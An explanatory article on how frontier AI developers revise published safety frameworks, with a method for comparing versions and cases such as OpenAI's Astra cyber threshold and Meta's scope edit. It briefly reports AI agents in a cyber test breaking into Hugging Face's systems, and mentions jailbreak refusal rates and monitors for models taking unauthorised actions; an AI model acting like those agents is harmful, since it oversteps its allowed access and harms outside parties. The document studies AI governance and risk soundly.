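# How frontier AI developers revise their published safety frameworks, and how to tell a weakening from a routine update

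## What safety frameworks promise and how they are revised

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds AI models at or near the leading edge of what AI can do sets out which dangerous abilities it tests those models for, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks deal with catastrophic harm, and the most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over the work of AI research.

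Developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily and have kept revising them. Anthropic revised its framework five times between February and July 2026. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these documents, so what a new version leaves out matters much more than it used to.

A framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements that the developer does, will do or may do something. They vary a lot in strength. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

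### A threshold in practice

Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI had to act on one of these promises in August 2026, with a model called Astra.

The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

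Deciding whether a model fits that description takes both tests and judgement. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that early evaluations and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out the Critical level. It gave fuller results on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second set from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet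 the Critical threshold.

The safeguards OpenAI must have depend on the model's capability level, according to passages collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Astra's safeguards had to address both people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added monitors that can halt suspicious activity, and limited who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

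OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that fell short of the new security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting. The threshold explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after an incident in July, in which AI agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after judging its safeguards sufficient, and published *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch.

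The framework had consequences and probably delayed OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough, and a small change to any of these could have led to a different outcome. If the threshold had required zero-days in "most" hardened systems instead of "many", Astra might have stayed at High, and the framework would then not have required OpenAI to meet the Critical standard during development. This is why people compare versions of these documents word by word.

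Other frameworks are less complete. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that all twelve had safeguards on deployment, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and only eight had conditions for halting development. The parts that developers are more likely to leave out include what they will do if a safeguard is not ready.

### Where frameworks came from

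METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

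That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such frameworks. Four more joined later. Twelve developers have now published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Not every signatory has published a framework. An early edition of METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and several other signatories without one, and noted that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

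Developers expected to revise their first safety frameworks. OpenAI called the beta version of its framework a "living document" when it published it, and Anthropic has used the same phrase. All twelve developers in METR's comparison said something about how they would update their policies. A change to a framework is therefore not, on its own, evidence of anything improper.

### Versions, and how developers account for them

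When a developer revises its framework, it may also publish a revision account, which is its own explanation of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected these accounts and the public versions of all twelve frameworks. Seven developers had revised their frameworks, nineteen times in total, and Zhu sorted their accounts into four forms.

The most complete form is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. A redline gives trivial edits the same prominence as important ones. The redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy marks 15 passages. Six are editorial, such as a new date or a one-word insertion, and the reader has to work out which of the other nine matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the policy.

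Six revisions came with an itemised changelog, a list of individual changes usually found at the back of the new version. OpenAI's changelog for version 2 has twelve numbered entries. How much a reader learns from an entry depends on how the developer words it. One entry in Microsoft's 2026 changelog reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would have to compare the two versions to discover that Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months.

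Four revisions came with a narrative account, meaning prose that describes the revision, typically an announcement post. These accounts can be very long without being specific. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of its version 3.0 contained three discrete items in 14,274 words, while Google DeepMind's account of its own version 3.0 contained three in 863 words.

And some developers publish nothing. xAI has revised its framework four times and has not explained any of the revisions.

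The table lists the labelled framework versions that the seven developers had published by the end of July 2026, and the form in which they explained each revision.

| Developer and framework | Versions | Form of revision account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 Mar 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 Apr 2026), 3.2 (29 Apr 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) | Itemised for 2.0 and 2.1; narrative for 3.0; redline for the rest |
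| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 Apr 2025) | Itemised |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sep 2025), 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) | Narrative for 2.0 and 3.0; itemised for 3.1 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework; from Dec 2025, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), then 20 Aug 2025, 30 Dec 2025, 30 Jun 2026 | None |
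| Meta, Frontier AI Framework; from 2026, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 Apr 2026) | Itemised |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025), second version (Feb 2026) | Itemised |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | First version (17 Jun 2024), 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) | Narrative |

A developer's practice can change well before its framework does. OpenAI announced in its August post on pacing that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described procedures OpenAI had introduced since that post, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release.

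Version labels also don't reflect every change. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced with altered text under the same label or at the same web address. Nearly all the differences were immaterial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. Meta's March 2025 replacement was more serious. It kept the label "version 1.1" but removed from the framework's scope any models that match the existing frontier without exceeding it.

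Commitments can also move between documents, since several developers keep companion documents beside the main framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has a compliance framework and a roadmap of safety goals. It keeps old roadmap goals on a public page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, with their original wording and target dates. It has been less careful with the compliance framework. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

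### Who approves a revision

Developers revise their own safety frameworks. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, proposed changes. The board of directors approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.2 also gave the trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewer. These powers let the trust check how Anthropic applies its policy, but they don't let it veto changes to the policy's wording.

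At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk and safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils in its framework. In version 3.0 it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so the text no longer shows which body decides.

These arrangements make a framework somewhat independent of the product team that wants to release a model, but much less independent of the company, whose leaders are responsible for its revenue as well as its safety.

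### Correction or retreat

A developer may revise its framework to fix a rule that worked badly or to remove one that had become inconvenient, and the edited sentence can be identical in both cases.

Anthropic's first policy required a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and that October, Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline itself. It explained that the extra days had allowed better "elicitation", or drawing out everything a model can do, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason is sensible, because a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, and then the threshold never triggers. But the company also responded to a missed deadline by doubling the interval, at a time when models were improving quickly. A redline would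 show only the change from three months to six, which is consistent with both an effort to improve testing and a weaker commitment.

Developers and critics can read larger revisions very differently. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as the result of more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and said it was reinforcing what had worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people had relied on. Mowshowitz allowed that the original promises might have been a mistake and thanked Anthropic for announcing openly, and in advance, that it would not keep them, but argued that it should still face consequences for breaking them.

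## Why a developer would change a published commitment

Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagreed about version 3.0 partly because they expected different things of a safety framework. People who see a framework as a first attempt at a hard technical problem expect later versions to look quite different, while those who see it as a promise made under commercial pressure expect the developer to drop the expensive parts first. Both views have good arguments, and there is now some evidence to test them against.

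### Rules that needed fixing

Developers wrote their first thresholds before any model came near them, so they had to guess. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for a model capable of "autonomous replication", which roughly means copying itself and keeping itself running without human help. In its changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but no longer thought this level of ability called for the stronger safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. The same revision added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. Changes in both directions fit the explanation that a developer is correcting guesses, since it should sometimes find that it guessed too leniently.

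Tests go out of date even faster. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can't measure any further improvement. Anthropic's board used to approve specific tests in advance, but the company's best tests changed too often for this to be practical. Version 2.0 instead required staff to argue from the best available evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a related problem. Advances in reasoning had let the company improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. These are good reasons for flexibility, but flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to say beforehand which result should trigger the safeguards.

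The most detailed case for revision is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led the writing of version 3.0 at Anthropic, so he is partly defending his own work. He argues that a commitment prompts a company to act only if it is ambitious but achievable, and gives Anthropic's rule on jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons as an example. To meet it, teams with other priorities had to build classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, and get partners who serve the models to use them too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without the policy.

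Staff generally understood the next level up to mean protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff could try long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline moved, but the official target didn't help with either. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

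This example only partly supports the idea that Anthropic was learning from experience, because at least some people had doubted the rule from early on. Karnofsky writes that he already thought security against states was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, and had assumed that companies would eventually "figure something out". A commenter on the post recalls telling people for years that Anthropic would change this standard before it had to meet it. The situation had changed by 2026 because the deadline was close and regulation that would bind every developer had not arrived.

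### Promises that are cheap at first

A developer gets most of the reputational benefit and regulatory goodwill from a commitment when it publishes it, but the burden comes later and all at once. Suppose a company promises not to release a model above a certain level without a safeguard that takes nine months to build. The promise may require no sacrifice for two years, until a model crosses the threshold. The company must then either give up nine months of sales or rewrite the promise.

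In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher's summary in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they argue first that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for it won't tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns. Even a company that sincerely cares about safety faces this pressure, because it can't stay at the frontier without those backers.

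Events so far support a narrower prediction, that companies seem much more likely to drop a commitment if keeping it would hold them back a lot. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the protections of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. In August 2026 OpenAI held up work on Astra. Both steps were inconvenient, but the companies took them. The commitment that Anthropic dropped, however, might have stopped it for years. On commitments of that size, Karnofsky largely agrees with Hermle and Leicht. He wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. Still, a handful of cases from two companies can't show how much of a burden a company will accept.

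A developer can also avoid a commitment without rewriting it, by finding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" at Anthropic, and similar pressure to describe safeguards as on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky had a reason to emphasize the faults of a policy he was replacing, but he was also giving readers grounds to doubt his own employer's risk assessments, which makes his account more believable.

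This kind of pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. More than nine months after turning on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a randomised controlled trial. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", unable to show that a model is safe or to convince others that it is dangerous. Comparing versions of a framework won't reveal a bad decision made in the grey zone, because the text stays the same.

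According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's two justifications for version 3.0 of its safety framework is that staff can be more honest about a high risk if declaring it no longer forces the company to pause. That is plausible, but the declaration also protects the public less, because the company has promised to do less in response.

### Competitor-linked clauses

Some frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards because of what rivals have released. METR suggested a strict version of this clause in 2023. Under it, a cautious developer might continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

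Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to version 2.0. The clause applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. The footnote did not limit how far Anthropic could lower them, but if it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and push the US government to regulate.

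OpenAI's clause, in section 4.3 of its version 2, sets stricter conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to show that it is. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a sentence from OpenAI's announcement that mentioned none of these conditions, although the next sentence of the announcement listed most of them.

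Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework may matter as much. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Section 4.2 doesn't include the conditions in section 4.3, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary approval without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

Google DeepMind makes comparison with other models part of its normal test for acceptable risk. Under version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), reviewers deciding whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold may consider what else is publicly available. If similarly capable models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Google may also judge its security adequate because it matches the security of similar models, whereas OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than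 those of the rival it cites.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mostly requires the company to do more when its rivals are careful. Anthropic will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if it has not yet matched its competitors and has strong evidence that every one with a highly capable model has contained the risk. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. If Anthropic goes ahead in a dangerous environment partly because others pose similar risks, it must publish its comparison with them. If that comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Karnofsky says these commitments are mainly meant to signal intentions.

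### Two firms pointing at each other

An invented example shows how these clauses could go wrong. Two firms, Alder and Birch, each require safeguards that stop 95 of every 100 serious attempts at misuse, but each also allows itself to match the other's safeguards instead. Neither can see all of the other's protections, such as account bans, so each underestimates the other's success rate by five percentage points.

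Alder tests Birch's model, gets a score of 90, and lowers its own safeguards to 90. Birch then tests Alder's model, gets 85, and lowers its safeguards to 85. Alder tests Birch's model again, gets 80, and lowers its own safeguards to 80. If each firm faces 1,000 serious attempts a year, the combined number that succeed has risen from 100 to 350. Neither firm wanted a race, and each can justify every reduction with a test result.

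OpenAI's rule about staying more protective would prevent this if the firms could measure accurately, because two firms can't each be more protective than the other. With the same five-point error, the rule only slows the decline. Alder sees Birch at 90 and goes to 91, Birch sees Alder at 86 and goes to 87, and Alder sees Birch at 82 and goes to 83. So the rule depends heavily on knowing what rivals do, which Karnofsky says is very hard. Even with perfect measurement, if a careless third firm stopped only 60 attempts in 100, Alder and Birch could both drop to 61, provided they judged that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

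A fixed standard isn't always better, though. Suppose Alder still blocks 80% of attempts while Birch insists on blocking 95%, and Birch's slower releases drive away most of its customers. Birch now faces 400 attempts a year, of which 20 succeed, and Alder faces 1,600, of which 320 succeed, for a total of 340. If Birch had settled for 90% and kept half the market, the total would have been 300. With these numbers, insisting on 95% results in fewer successful attempts than settling for 90% only if Birch keeps more than a third of the market.

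Anthropic argues more broadly that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that calls for everyone to slow down are more credible from a company in the lead. Gallagher, who criticizes version 3.0, agrees that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

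The argument is reasonable, but any developer can make it, including the least careful one, and nobody knows how far behind a pause would leave a developer. It justifies changing some commitments much better than others. Halting training for a year might let a rival take the lead, but publishing a complete changelog would not.

### Why changelogs leave things out

So competition doesn't easily explain why developers describe their revisions so incompletely. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations.

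The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a large organisation, specialists see their own part of the work, so nobody sees how far the whole has drifted from its rules. At an AI company, the people who write the changelog may list only the changes they intended, because they never learn that another team reworded a promise about security audits. If this is the cause, changelogs should be incomplete, but there is no reason to expect the omissions to favour the company.

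John Meyer and Brian Rowan described "decoupling", in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that doesn't match what it does. If a safety framework is partly for show, decoupling predicts that the developer will advertise changes that strengthen it and more often leave changes that weaken it unreported.

To tell these apart, a reader can sort a revision's changes into those that weaken a commitment and those that strengthen one, then check what share of each the developer's account leaves out. Similar shares would fit structural secrecy, and a larger share for weakenings would fit decoupling. Zhu found that weakenings went unreported more often. But developers also described many changes only by theme, without listing the individual edits, and Zhu thinks structural secrecy explains that better. Both could easily be happening in the same company.

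Leaving removed commitments out of Zhu's count of weakenings barely narrows the gap, so little of it can be due to changelog writers forgetting deleted sentences more easily than reworded ones. The pattern still doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts. Showing intent would take internal evidence, such as a draft changelog that lists a weakening missing from the published version.

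## How to compare two versions of a framework

A developer's own account of a revision can leave things out, so a reader who wants to know what changed has to compare the texts. Zhu published a detailed set of rules for comparing them. A patient reader can apply the rules by hand, since the older versions Zhu traced contained between 17 and 73 commitments each.

### Getting the right files

The first step is to find out which versions exist. METR's index is a good place to start, but Zhu used such lists only to find candidates, then confirmed each version from the developer's own pages or from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. A gap in the numbering does not prove that a version is missing, since Meta labelled its first framework version 1.1.

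Archived copies matter even when the developer still hosts the old version, because the developer may have replaced the original file. Zhu found nine such replacements. OpenAI, for example, changed some punctuation, and Magic updated the test scores it had used to justify a threshold but kept the threshold. Microsoft repaired garbled text, so a copy of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) in which it promises to keep risk "at lor medium" is the earlier file.

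It helps to record where and when each file was available, and to compute its hash, a short string derived from the file's contents. If two files with the same label have different hashes, their contents differ. Copies on other sites can fill gaps but may be incomplete. For example, the policy database AGORA has a plain-text copy of the framework published by Meta (2025), with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing.

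### Listing commitments and finding their counterparts

Next, the reader lists every commitment in the old version. Under Zhu's rules, a sentence counts if the developer is its subject and it contains a verb such as "will", "intend" or "may". It also counts if it describes a practice in the present tense, as in Microsoft's "We apply state-of-the-art safety mitigations", because readers of a policy will take it as a standing promise. Conditional promises count too, but definitions, reports of past tests, and observations such as Microsoft's remark that AI technology "continues to develop rapidly" don't.

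Each line of the list should hold one promise. How finely to divide the text is partly a matter of taste, but it affects the result. If a developer's changelog mentions a topic only in general terms, splitting one changed promise into three turns one unreported change into three.

For each commitment, the reader then looks for its counterpart, the passage in the new version that governs the same thing, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. Software that highlights differences helps only partly, because it often shows a moved passage as one deletion and one insertion. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets two drafts of a model framework side by side. The rules on when to assess risk move from the end of the risk-assessment part in the August draft to the beginning in the November one. A hurried reader who sees the deletion may conclude that METR dropped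 them.

If a commitment has no counterpart in the new version, it may have moved to a companion document. Zhu first recorded Anthropic's plans for security audits as removed in version 3.0, and reclassified them as relocated only after rechecking the disputed entries. The companion document must also date from about the same time as the new version. Zhu did not search OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework for commitments missing from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, because it was published thirteen months after version 2.

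The reader classifies each commitment in the old version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document, then checks the new version for commitments that the developer added. Removal counts as a weakening. So does relocation, because the developer may be able to change or withdraw the other document more easily.

### Deciding whether a change is material

A change is material if it affects any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence of a result. The table applies this test to the second versions of two companies' frameworks, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

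| Dimension | Example | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Microsoft used to screen mainly models that it was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. It now screens models that fall under frontier AI laws, plus some fine-tuned ones. | Unclear without checking the laws |
| Threshold or trigger | Microsoft added a round of screening after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. | Stronger |
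| Actor | At Meta, "a leadership team" used to approve releases. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk now decides. | Unclear, since responsibility is clearer but fewer people have to agree |
| Strength of obligation | At Microsoft, an assessment of risk factors outside the model used to inform the model's risk rating. It now "may also inform" the rating. | Weaker |
| Disclosure | Microsoft used to publish updates on adoption "where appropriate". It now promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days. | Stronger |
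| Consequence | Meta used to limit access to a High-risk model to a core research team. It now promises "heightened access controls". | Weaker |

Zhu ranks the wording of commitments in four levels of strength. "Must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice are the strongest, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Moving to a lower level weakens a commitment even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. A developer can also weaken a commitment by adding a qualifier and leaving the verb unchanged. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most developers use phrases like "as appropriate" or "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing development.

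Whether deleting an item from a list is a material change depends on how the original wording introduced the item. Suppose a developer promises to test for "dangerous capabilities, including help with nuclear weapons", and later deletes the part about nuclear weapons. This change is material because "including" committed the developer to testing for the listed item, even though the list wasn't necessarily complete. If the original wording was "dangerous capabilities, for example help with nuclear weapons", the item only illustrated a general promise, which still stands without it.

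Some wording makes it hard to tell whether a deletion is material. Microsoft's 2025 framework mentioned other forms of monitoring, "including for example" automated checks on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The 2026 version doesn't mention these checks. "Including" suggests that the deletion is material, while "for example" suggests that it isn't. Microsoft had promised the monitoring only "as appropriate", so it gave up little either way, but the deletion is still worth noting.

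### Checking the developer's account

Zhu classifies each material change by what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. The change is announced if they would learn which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or a specific group of commitments, but not the direction. Otherwise it is silent. A change covered only by a vague entry is still silent. For example, Microsoft's 2026 changelog ends with "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", which could refer to almost anything.

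Zhu's strict count of silent changes includes partly announced ones, and the lenient count excludes them. Of Microsoft's 21 material changes, the company announced three, partly announced five and didn't announce the other 13. The silent share is therefore 86% (18 of 21) by the strict count and 62% (13 of 21) by the lenient count.

Only the company's own publications count as its account of the revision, not a post by an individual employee, like Karnofsky's on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, even if the post explains the revision better than the official announcement. This step also involves the most judgement. When Zhu had language models repeat the coding, they agreed closely about which changes were material, but much less about whether the developer had announced them fully or only partly.

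### Five changes, from trivial to serious

The most trivial change is to a contributor's surname, which Google DeepMind corrected in version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025. That correction changed no commitment, so it needs no further checking. In March the company repaired a link in the same document, but Zhu could not see the new address in the extracted text. If a commitment depends on a linked page, the reader should open the link in both versions.

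Microsoft lengthened the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, a small but real change. Zhu counts it as a partly announced weakening because Microsoft wrote in the changelog only that it was "adjusting" the interval. Microsoft's stated reason, alignment with regulation, is plausible, since the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. But Microsoft could have kept the six-month interval and still complied.

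Another entry in the same changelog matters more. It describes "adjusting the cadence" of deeper capability assessments, the in-depth tests of whether a model has a dangerous capability. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat these tests at least every six months. Under the 2026 version, it repeats them if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it. Microsoft still runs a lighter screening every six months, which can lead to an in-depth test, but if the screening misses something, Microsoft no longer has to run the in-depth test by a set date.

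Google DeepMind's edit is harder to interpret. Version 2.0 of its framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. As Zhu quotes it, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 deleted "(e.g. 2x)". The announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its definitions, which indicates that they changed but hardly suggests that a number was removed.

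Under the rule for lists, this deletion shouldn't count as a weakening, because "e.g." introduces an illustration. Zhu counts it as one anyway because the threshold lost its numerical reference point. That seems right, since readers can no longer tell whether an acceleration of 1.5 times would come close to meeting the threshold. The rule therefore can't be applied mechanically.

Two other edits to the same sentence are easier to classify. "Can or has been used" became "has been used", so the threshold no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so. "2020-2024 rates" became "historical rates", which may rise over time. If progress ran at a speed of 1 through 2024 and has run at 1.5 since, a model that raises it to 2 would double the 2020-2024 rate but exceed the recent rate by only a third.

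Meta's unlabelled change of scope is more serious and was much harder to find. In February 2025, Meta applied version 1.1 to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. By 28 March, it had deleted "match or". Under the new wording, a company whose models only ever matched the most advanced ones would never have had to apply the framework.

Zhu found one other material edit in the replaced file. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards a "catastrophic outcome". It changed that phrase to "threat scenario", meaning a sequence of events that could lead to such an outcome. The new wording probably made the rule easier to trigger, and it matched the table of thresholds elsewhere in the document. Meta may have been tidying up the text, but that explains this edit much better than it explains the deletion of "match or".

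The changelog in Meta's 2026 version doesn't mention the replacement. It describes the old definition as covering models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which was true only of the altered file. Someone relying on the changelog would think that Meta had simply widened its scope in 2026. The new definition is wider than the altered one. It covers models that are likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a catastrophic risk area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. But the narrower wording stood for about a year, and readers need a copy of the original file to see that Meta had started with a broader definition.

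Meta made its most consequential change openly. The changelog shows that its rule for a High-risk model changed from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026. For Critical models, "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's announcement post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version "more rigorous".

The labels make the change look larger than it was. Meta's 2025 table already required staff to reduce a High-risk model's risk to moderate levels. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, interpreted this as allowing release once Meta had dealt with the risk. The 2026 version also raises the standard of evidence by requiring Meta to validate its mitigations and, before external release, to have "strong additional evidence" that they can withstand attacks. Still, "Do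 not release" set a default that staff had to overcome, and the new wording removes that default. Zhu counts the change as an announced weakening and flags it as mixed.

Meta also changed the thresholds. According to the changelog, the main test for both High and Critical used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute to" one. The model now has to be a material factor, but no longer an essential one. This tightens the Critical threshold, at least for dangers that arise during development. For High, it may be little more than a rewording, because the 2025 table already put a model there if it gave "significant uplift" (help towards carrying out a threat scenario). The changelog openly describes the softer consequences but seems to overstate the tightening.

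It also omits a change that strengthened the framework. Meta considers only catastrophes that are "net new", meaning nobody could cause them with existing tools. In 2026 it specified that these tools exclude general-purpose AI. Under the old wording, if a rival released a model that made a catastrophe possible, that catastrophe could have stopped counting as net new, and Meta's framework would no longer have covered it. A developer that wanted only to look good would have advertised this change, so the omission is weak evidence of carelessness.

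### What the wording cannot settle

A developer can change its public wording without changing its internal practice. Microsoft may still discuss its framework every six months, since "at least every twelve months" allows that. The old wording also doesn't prove that the earlier discussions took place. Stelling and colleagues list the gap between documented commitments and actual practice as a limitation of their study. Reports on individual models are better evidence of practice, because they can show which tests a developer ran and when. A weaker promise still matters even if practice hasn't changed, because outsiders lose their grounds for complaint if practice changes later.

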